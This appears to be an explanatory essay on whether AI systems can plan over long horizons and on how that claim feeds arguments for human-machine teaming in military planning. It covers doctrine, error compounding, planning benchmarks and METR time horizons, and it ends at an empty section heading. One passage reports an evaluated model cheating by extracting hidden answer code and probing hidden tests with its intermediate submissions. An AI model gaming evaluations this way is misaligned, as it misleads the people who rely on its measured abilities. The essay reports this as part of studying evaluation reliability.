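# Can AI systems plan over long horizons? The claim and its use in arguments for human-machine teaming in the military

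## What the claim says and how the argument from it runs

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets and draft parts of plans, and the United States intends to use it in planning whole campaigns. Many writers on military AI hold that AI systems are bad at planning over long periods and at handling unfamiliar situations. They conclude that people must stay involved in military decisions, usually in a team with the machine. This argument moves from a claim about what machines can do to a conclusion about how to run a military, which requires assumptions that writers seldom state.

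Planning means choosing a sequence of actions in advance to reach a goal, and revising it as events unfold. It continues after the fighting starts, as when a staff reroutes its trucks because a bridge has fallen.

### What makes a plan long

The planning horizon is how far ahead a plan reaches. People measure it in dependent steps, elapsed time, or the delay before results arrive, and often do not say which. For example, a staff's plan to supply a force abroad for three months has a three-month horizon if measured in elapsed time.

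Such a plan has many steps that depend on one another. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe how US Army artillery units get their ammunition. Planners forecast what the guns will need from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy situation. They collect stock reports from every firing unit, check them against what is available in the supply chain, and write an order. Then they work out how to move the shells forward, over routes that may cross other commanders' areas. A bad forecast leads to a bad order, and the trucks carry the wrong load. Over three months the staff repeats this process many times, and each cycle affects later ones because shells fired in the second week are no longer in the depot in the sixth.

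Elapsed time is a separate difficulty. An instruction to bring everything through one port has few steps, but it has to remain sensible for ninety days while roads wash out, units move and host governments change their minds. Late feedback is another difficulty. A staff that decides in the first week how many spare engines to stock may not learn until the tenth, when the weather turns, that it ordered too few. By then it is too late to correct the mistake or to learn by trial and error.

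A task can be long in one of these senses and short in the others. The computer game Dota 2 has about 20,000 time steps at which a player can act, compared with roughly 80 moves in a game of chess, but they all fall within one match and the result comes at the end of it. In military supply, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the firing units project their needs only 24 to 72 hours ahead, so much of a three-month supply effort consists of short plans made within a rough long one. A system that planned poorly over ninety days but replanned well every third day might do much of that work, but not all of it, because somebody has to load the ships weeks before any unit reports a shortage.

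Novelty is separate from how long a plan runs. A situation is novel if it differs from a system's training or design in a way that matters to the decision. Three months of supply runs along a quiet road may involve nothing new, while an unfamiliar drone that attacks trucks at night can make the first day novel. A 2025 CSET report on decision support for commanders uses the term "context shifts" and warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings meaningfully different from their training data. Longer plans meet more surprises, which is one reason writers confuse length with novelty. But if a test lengthens a task and changes its conditions at the same time, its results can't show which change made the system fail.

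### Levels of war and the planning process

Military writers divide war into three levels. Tactics concerns fighting, such as how a company takes a bridge or how a pilot shoots down another aircraft. Strategy concerns what a state wants from a war and the means it will commit. The operational level lies between them. At this level, commanders arrange battles, movements and supply into a campaign, which is a series of related operations over weeks to years that serves a strategic aim. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026), which sets out how the US Air Force teaches the subject to mid-career officers, describes operational planning as turning strategic guidance into specific activities.

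The levels correspond only roughly to planning horizons, because some work above the tactical level also has a short horizon. The joint air tasking cycle, by which US commanders assign aircraft to targets, is operational-level work, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put its lead time at 72 hours. Planners handle hundreds of targets in each cycle. They match weapons to targets, aircraft to weapons, and crews, escorts and tankers to aircraft, and start again when the matches do not fit. This planning involves many tightly dependent steps, but the plan reaches only a few days ahead.

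US joint doctrine, in a manual called Joint Publication 5-0 whose current edition dates from July 2025, sets out an order of work for planning staffs:

1. Planning initiation: the staff receives guidance from above and begins work.
2. Mission analysis: the staff defines the problem, its limits, its risks and the decisions to come, before proposing any solution.
3. Course-of-action development: the staff writes several candidate plans, each of which is a "course of action".
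4. Analysis and wargaming: the staff plays each candidate against a likely enemy response.
5. Comparison of the candidates.
6. Approval: the commander chooses.
7. Development of the plan or order that tells units what to do.

When the situation is poorly defined, staffs add a method called operational design to help them work out what the problem is. Under doctrine, then, staffs can deal with novelty before most of the candidate plans exist. The work also continues after the order is issued. Students at the college run their chosen course of action through two days of simulated execution and then brief the commander on what to change.

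AI enters this process mainly through decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Different products serve different steps. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which two students with a set of AI agents did the mission analysis step alongside a conventional staff of 14. (An agent is an AI model that acts in repeated steps with tools and sees the results of its actions.) Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that writes several candidate plans, or courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes software used closer to the decision, which presents a commander with ranked courses of action.

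With the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system now in use across US commands, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This is the best-known gain so far, and it has little to do with planning far ahead. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute such gains to gathering scattered data, keeping it current and passing it on. The extensions they propose, which do not yet exist, are mostly of the same kind, such as a draft ammunition order that stays up to date until a commander sends it, or an aircraft scheduler like those parcel companies use for vans. Their study does not cover the setting of objectives, the most strategic stage of the air tasking cycle.

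The Department of War has a wider ambition. Its AI strategy (2026) lists a project, Agent Network, which is to develop agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. If agents take on campaign planning, the claim about long horizons applies directly to what the department is buying.

In human-machine teaming, a person "in the loop" must approve each action, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. The Department of War promises commanders options within seconds in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its press release on the project, and says that they remain in charge of every decision, which describes a person in the loop. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does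 not cover decision-support systems. A commander in the loop who picks one of three plans written by a machine has approved an action, but the machine did the planning. If machines plan badly, it is not obvious that choosing among bad plans solves the problem.

### Who says it, and on what evidence

The closest statement to the claim about long horizons comes from Paul Scharre, a former US infantryman and Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) reviews how AI agents play chess, go, poker and computer strategy games. He finds that in StarCraft II and Dota 2, agents rely on their superiority in small-unit tactics, "perhaps to the detriment of long-term planning".

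Earlier in the same article, Scharre writes that agents appear to have "major advantages over humans in coordination and long-term planning". The two remarks are compatible because they rest mostly on different games. In chess, go and poker, agents make moves that look weak at first and pay off much later. The shortfall appears in real-time strategy games, which have hidden information and far more possible actions. The division is not clean, since he also praises the Dota 2 agents for shifting their forces around the map as a match develops, and he concedes that the planning advantage is not always present. His finding is mixed and hedged with a "perhaps", so it does not support the flat statement that AI cannot plan ahead.

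His explanation of the weakness is narrower than the claim that others build on it. He says AI systems often learn a poorer strategy when it is easier to discover. If an agent can win by out-shooting its opponent, training does little to push it toward anything subtler. This explanation describes what training rewarded, and it leaves open whether the same kind of system could learn to plan further ahead if quick tactical wins were not available.

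Other writers emphasize AI's difficulty with novel situations. Hoffman (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, a review for the National Defense University Press, reports the British scholar Kenneth Payne's view that AI programs may be tactically brilliant at a narrow task but cannot understand a situation outside their programming and data, and will therefore make "limited strategists". Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), say that AI struggles with new battlefield situations, whereas experienced people adapt. They recommend human-machine teaming, though as co-founders of a decision-support consultancy they have a commercial interest in that recommendation. *AI at War*, a newsletter essay, reports a different argument by Christopher Denzel, that operational art, the skill of designing campaigns, depends on causal reasoning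 under uncertainty, for which AI may be poorly equipped.

These authors mean different things by "AI". Scharre's evidence comes from agents that learned to play particular games. Payne's book dates from 2021, before the spread of the large language models that now drive many planning tools, and Solly and Tarshish write mostly about vehicles and systems that learn from battlefield data. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper that takes the military as its main example, recommends naming the particular systems under discussion. That advice applies here because a finding about a StarCraft agent, whether it supports the claim or counts against it, is weak evidence about a language model that drafts courses of action.

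### The argument in five premises

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and AI systems that work on it together. No author mentioned so far gives the full argument from the machine's weakness to the need for a team, so the version below combines their separate statements.

1. AI systems fail on long plans.
2. AI systems fail in novel situations.
3. War is long and novel.
4. People do better than AI systems under those conditions.
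5. A person teamed with the machine supplies what the machine lacks.

Therefore people must stay involved in military decisions.

The argument needs only one of premises 1 and 2. If machines could plan well over long horizons but still failed when conditions changed, the argument would still work in a slightly different form. Premises 4 and 5 have no substitute, and they receive the least attention. Scharre does not need all the premises. He wants militaries to combine human and machine thinking because the two are good at different things, and he expects the combination to be hard to get right.

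The two premises need different evidence. To test the first, an experimenter would give one system tasks with increasing numbers of dependent steps, keep each step equally hard, and measure how the success rate falls. The effects of elapsed time and late feedback would need separate trials. To test the second, the experimenter would keep the task length fixed and change the terrain, the rules or the enemy's methods. Both tests are harder to run for military tasks because, as the CSET report says, data about combat is limited. Developers and testers therefore have to use exercises and simulations instead.

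The third premise is hard to dispute as a claim about war in general, but much less secure as a claim about each job within a war. Assessing it requires military history and close study of daily staff work. The CSET report distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which good models and directly observed data are lacking. A three-month supply plan needs both kinds, because it depends on how much fuel convoys burn and on what the enemy will do next. One could sample staff decisions and record how many steps each involved, how far ahead it reached, how soon its result was known, and whether anything about it was new. Tomorrow's ammunition order would probably involve few steps, a short horizon, a quick result and little that is new.

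The fourth premise needs a human baseline, a measure of how well people do on the same task under the same conditions. Without one, a machine's poor score may show only that the task is hard. Solly and Tarshish open with a case that illustrates the danger. In 2014 US Central Command expected Iraqi forces to hold off a few thousand Islamic State fighters advancing on Mosul. But the Iraqi rolls were padded with "ghost soldiers" who existed mainly on the payroll, and the city fell. Solly and Tarshish tell the story to show that no algorithm could have made up for bad data, but people made the estimate, and the bad data misled them too.

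Testing the fifth premise requires comparing the team with each of its members working alone, including in cases where the machine is wrong, because those are the cases in which the person is supposed to contribute. The staff college trial had a human baseline, which many tests lack, but it compared people with and without AI and did not test the machine by itself. Such a design can show whether the tool helps a staff, but not what the two students added to the tool. Hoffman notes that Payne recounts several experiments and wargames with "centaur" teams, pairings of human decision-makers and AI that the chess champion Garry Kasparov first promoted, but judges Payne's ideas about them inconclusive.

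The "must" in the conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. They describe what particular machines can do at a particular date, so they support a human role only while those abilities stay the same. Solly and Tarshish allow for this when they write that machines fail in unfamiliar situations "at least for now". An argument for keeping people in charge whatever machines can do would need other grounds, such as law or moral responsibility.

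## Why plans fail as they get longer

Premise 1 of the argument is that AI systems fail on long plans. Researchers have three main explanations for these failures: small errors add up, the system loses track of the situation its own actions create, or it searches badly among possible plans and cannot tell a good one from a bad one. The remedies differ, so it matters which explanation applies. Nearly all the evidence comes from puzzles and software tasks, and it covers the number of dependent steps much better than elapsed time or late feedback.

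### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened at earlier steps, and a single error ruins the plan. The whole plan then succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time. A plan has an even chance of success when p^n = 0.5, or n = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999.

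Review has the same effect as making the machine more accurate. If a reviewer catches and corrects a share c of the errors before they do harm, the remaining error rate is (1 − c) times the original. With a 1% error rate and c = 0.8, 0.2% of steps still go wrong, and a plan of about 346 steps has an even chance of success. That is five times the length possible without review at the same odds. The 80% is only an illustration, since the share of errors that human reviewers catch has to be measured by experiment.

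An even chance is also a low standard for an ammunition order. The lengths shrink quickly as the standard rises:

| Errors remaining per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2% (1%, with review that catches 80%) | 346 | 53 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 105 | 10 |

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of this argument in a debate at New York University, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A large language model (LLM) writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is another chance to go wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make similar assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, with a constant and independent error rate and no self-correction, but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Once step accuracy is high, a tiny improvement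 makes much longer plans feasible. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible plan ten times longer. The formula rules out long plans only if accuracy stops improving and the system cannot recover from mistakes.

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a continuous version, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. The success rate is then 2^(−t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. For an 80% success rate, the task can be about a third as long as the half-life, and for 99%, about a seventieth.

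Ord fitted this curve to data from METR, a research organisation that defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the time horizon at 80% success was a quarter of that at 50%, while a constant failure rate would make it about a third. Ord judged the difference to be within the noise. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one of them means failing the task, and that agents at the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

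People's success fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than a fifth of those that took twelve hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed less than 1% of the twelve-hour tasks. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, an arithmetic slip, since twelve hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half.) Ord warns that pooling people of different ability could also produce this slower decline. The tasks also had answers that a computer could score and involved no other agents, so nobody was working against the plan.

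### Where the simple model breaks

An agent can notice that a command failed and try again. An error that it repairs delays the plan but does not ruin it. Much military work also allows errors to be repaired, such as when a supply staff replans every few days.

Errors may also cluster. If a 1% error rate comes from rare bad patches of five errors each, about 82% of 100-step plans contain no errors, compared with 37% when errors are independent. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely, and plans then fail more often than the formula predicts because it assumes independent errors.

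Sinha and colleagues tested whether that happens. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning, because the list of words serves as the plan. The models in this experiment answered directly, without reasoning first. Almost every model got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, more than half the runs of Qwen3-32B, the best performer, had at least one mistake.

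Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on, so a constant error rate does not explain the result. The decline might come from the length of the conversation, or from the model's own earlier errors, which are part of the text it is continuing. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models (more than 200 billion parameters) stayed almost perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. They also found it in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including a simulated shopping site.

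Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Deleting the old answers helped models that don't reason first. Self-conditioning is therefore a fault of particular designs, and developers can work around it.

A final test measured the longest list of numbers that models could add up correctly in one turn at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the p^n model, GPT-5's length corresponds to one error in roughly 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to one in about 540. Both error rates are well below 1%, yet the lengths differ by a factor of 18. These models are now more than a year old, and addition is a lenient test of length because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. The test also measures whether a model can carry out a plan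 somebody else wrote, rather than whether it can plan, and a headquarters could use a spreadsheet for the addition.

Whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on remains in dispute. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew his hypothesis that the failure rate is constant. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve with an extra parameter, k. A k of 1 means the failure rate is constant, a lower k means it falls during the task, and a higher k means it rises. The estimated k was below 1 for every model and near 0.6 for most, compared with about 0.37 for people. If this is right, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

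*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve cannot establish this, because each point on it comes from different tasks. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on the hard ones and 100 minutes on the easy ones. Its failure rate within any one task is constant. Across the whole set, success drops to 50% at 26 minutes but takes until 100 minutes to reach 25%, because by then almost all the tasks the agent solves are easy. Someone who saw only the curve would conclude that the agent grew more reliable as it worked.

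Zhao avoids this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task, which show how much the tasks differ from one another. Zhao finds no evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task, and the rate seems to rise for five leading models in METR's earlier data release. The finding rests on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and in the newer release it depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. Even a real rise could mean either that errors compound or that a task's difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time a person needs for it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require trials of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data does not include.

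The dispute matters most where failure has serious consequences. Ord notes that two curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Nobody can yet tell from this data how long a task an armed force could give an agent if it needed 99% reliability.

### Losing track of the situation

A planner has to predict what the world will look like after each step. Computer scientists call a description of the world at one moment its "state". A system can choose sensible actions and still fail because it has the state wrong.

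In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tried to test this in isolation. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. The researchers reduced the game to one box in a straight corridor with the goal at the far end, so the solution is to keep moving in one direction until the box arrives. A model has almost no choices to make and mainly has to keep count of its moves. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and the model had to write out every move in a single response.

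The three models were DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b. Their accuracy declined once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and in the longest corridors they failed almost completely. Most of the errors were miscounts. In long corridors the models often repeated the same reasoning until they reached the output limit, and some answers put the player on the goal square as if the box were not in the way.

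The researchers then let the models describe the puzzle in a formal language and pass it to planning software. Of the models they tried, only GPT-5-mini could use the tools properly, and the gains were modest. Formal errors stopped the software in just 7 of 320 runs. But GPT-5-mini often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the software returned a valid solution to the wrong puzzle. A headquarters would face the same problem if a model misread a depot's fuel stocks and passed the figure to a reliable route planner.

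This may reveal little about AI in general. In their January 2026 preprint, Monti and colleagues inferred "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the abstract of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they instead suggest that when a model writes its answer in one pass, errors accumulate until it cannot recover. The scoring counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the correct one by a single move, and the models ran at medium reasoning effort. The researchers regard the corridors mainly as a sanity check, which may not carry over to richer kinds of planning.

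Newer models have gone well past 25 moves on a different puzzle. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested seven models on 400 four-by-four boards, on which numbered tiles slide into one empty space. Some boards also had blocked cells. Each board had a provably shortest solution of between 10 and 60 moves. The models had to write a complete solution in one response, without tools and without seeing the board change. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every board on all three attempts. A year earlier, Ling had co-authored a study in which leading models failed on the smaller three-by-three puzzle, making illegal moves and getting stuck in loops.

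The strongest models still wasted more moves on longer problems. Astra took roughly 63 moves on boards that needed 40, and on boards that needed 50 or 60 it took an average of 71 more than necessary. Extra moves have no consequences in a puzzle, but in a supply plan they burn fuel and keep convoys on the road for longer.

The weaker models failed outright more often. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved about 84% of boards up to 40 moves and about two-thirds of the longer ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 56% to 12%. Some of that drop may be due to blocked cells, because the longer boards always had two or three. Every board also had a shortest solution in which no tile has to move away from its place, so the models avoided one of the harder parts of planning. Even with these limits, the results make it hard to treat 25 moves as a ceiling for language models. Among models on sale in the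 same year, performance on the same boards ranged from perfect to very poor.

### Searching for a plan and checking it

A corridor requires no search, but most plans involve choices, and a choice that looks good now can block the goal later. Classical planning, an older branch of AI, deals with such problems. The user describes the starting state, the goal and the available actions, including what must be true before each action and what changes after it. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

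Take three blocks on a table. Block C sits on block A, and B stands alone. A move takes one block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another uncovered block. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Three moves are possible at the start:

- B onto C. This achieves half the goal at once but leaves A at the bottom of the pile, so the planner has to undo it later.
- C onto B. This frees A but covers B, so C has to move again.
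- C onto the table. This achieves neither half of the goal, but B can then go onto C and A onto B, which completes the tower in three moves.

A planner finds the third option by trying sequences and recording which arrangements it has already reached. Three blocks allow only 13 arrangements, but the number grows very quickly with more blocks, so good planners also estimate which moves are promising. Loading a supply ship is the same kind of problem, because the cargo that troops need first has to go in last.

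*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) turned problems of this kind into a standard test for language models and found that even the best ones fell well short. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), whose title gave sceptics their slogan, reported that only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 wrote were executable and reached the goal. Performance fell sharply when the researchers disguised the problems by renaming the actions and objects. GPT-4o solved 35.5% of ordinary block problems without an example to follow, but none of 600 disguised ones. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were recalling plans for similar problems rather than working out new ones.

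They also found that models checked plans badly. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at verifying solutions than at finding them. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and then gave a wrong one.

Their remedy was to have a language model propose a plan and an external program test it against a formal description of the problem. If the plan fails, the model tries again using the program's criticism. Any plan that passes is correct to the extent that the description is. This does not help if the model never proposes a workable plan. Monti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10 to 12% of full Sokoban puzzles alone and about 43% with this kind of external testing, which used much more computation.

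The slogan is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since extended to 2026 models, compared language models with leading classical planners on 360 new problems of eight types. The problems were far harder than PlanBench's. PlanBench's involve at most five blocks and 16 steps, while the new set has up to 477 blocks and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

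| System | Problems solved (of 360) | Solved when disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (standard classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The disguised problems matter most because they defeated earlier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems without the disguise and only 14 fewer with it. Its reasoning often showed that it had recognised a famous puzzle despite the disguise, but it also did well on the four types of problem it never identified. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for moving passengers by lift. By the formula for accumulated error, a plan of that length would succeed less than a fifth of the time even if only 0.1% of steps contained an unrepaired error.

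Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse in some domains than its total would suggest. It solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Rovers, a resource-management problem, it solved 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The classical planners ran on one processor core with a 30-minute limit, while the language models needed clusters of expensive chips. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan and not just a valid one.

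Models did worse in other recent tests. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% of PlanBench's disguised block problems but GPT-5.2 solved only 6.2%. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results on larger problems. However, PlanBench disguises its problems with misleading words, while Corrêa and colleagues used random strings, and the models may have had different amounts of time to reason. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, 2026) tested the separate skills that planning requires, such as saying which actions are possible in a given state, and with few exceptions models scored below 65%. A model can evidently write long valid plans for some kinds of problem and still be unreliable on the basic steps in others.

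Corrêa and colleagues compared the models with software, and neither they nor Cheng and Ling tested people. Few staff officers could work out in their heads how to stack 477 blocks, so these scores are relevant only to premise 1 and are not evidence that people plan better than machines over many steps.

They also come from problems with a formal description and a goal that a program can test. Parts of military planning have both. For example, a program can check whether an aircraft has the range to reach its target, or whether two missions have booked the same tanker. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) notes that operational planning as a whole has no such test, and that a point the staff misses during mission analysis "propagates through the plan". A program can confirm that every truck has a route from the port and still pass a plan that fails because nobody asked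 whether the host government would keep the port open.

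## How far current models get on long tasks

METR's time horizon covers longer and more ordinary work than the planning problems in the last section, which had exact rules and a program to check each answer. At a 50% success rate, it rose from under four minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in 2026. But agents still go bankrupt in business simulations, and OpenAI reports that they fail at most of the jobs that would take a person half a working day. Whether premise 1 looks true depends heavily on which of these results a writer cites.

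### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR starts with a set of computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

METR then pays professionals to do most of the tasks, and times them. They average about five years of experience, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR tracks the results. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who finished it, which a few very slow attempts raise less than they would an ordinary average.

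Next, an agent attempts every task six times, and METR's reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of a task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. If an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and half of four-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour.

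A four-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and agents are usually several times faster. Repetition doesn't raise the figure, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. The measure is therefore a rough guide to how well an agent handles steps that depend on earlier ones. It is a poor guide to how well an agent handles long stretches of elapsed time or late feedback, because an agent that writes code can usually run it and see at once whether it works.

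### The rise since 2023

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons. The first five rows of the table come from that revision. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
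| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

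METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the January values are not exactly comparable with the later ones. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024.

The same proportional increase in the length of task a model can complete may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If Fithian is right, part of the early rise required little improvement in ability, and the more recent progress is harder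 to dismiss.

In the data that Ord analysed, people finished only about half of the hour-and-a-half tasks. By that crude comparison, the best models can now handle longer tasks than the people whose times were used to measure task length. The comparison puts those people at a disadvantage, because METR asked them to work as fast as possible on projects they had never seen. Still, it does not support premise 4, that people do better than AI systems on long tasks.

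### How firm the top figures are

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the other 26. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR also needs tasks that the model can't do, and few remain. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. The choice of tasks also affects shorter horizons. When METR revised the set, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed.

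Cheating adds another difficulty. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The result depends on how METR treats those runs:

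| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of the three measurements robust. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A military exercise scored by computer could have the same problem, since an agent could find a way to score well that would not work against a real enemy.

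The latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November. Its new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

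### When failure is costly

Few commanders would give a task to a system that fails at it half the time. Under the constant-failure-rate formula from the last section, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of 14 minutes.

Mythos Preview did worse than that at 80%. Published figures for its 80% horizon range from 3 hours 6 minutes to roughly 4 hours, the figure in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The shortfall also reduces the estimate of its 99% horizon. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, reaches 99% at about 4 minutes, or about 10 minutes if the 80% horizon is 4 hours. Both results are extrapolations, and the 16 hours is only a lower bound. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more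 tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A model with an even chance of completing two days of a programmer's work may be dependable only on tasks that would take the programmer a few minutes. Its failures are most dangerous where nobody can catch them in time, as with a forecast of how many shells a brigade will fire next month.

An average success rate can also mislead about a particular job. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If staff work follows the same pattern, a headquarters could use repeated trials to find out which routine jobs an agent does dependably, though it couldn't do this for a job nobody had seen before.

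### What the tasks leave out

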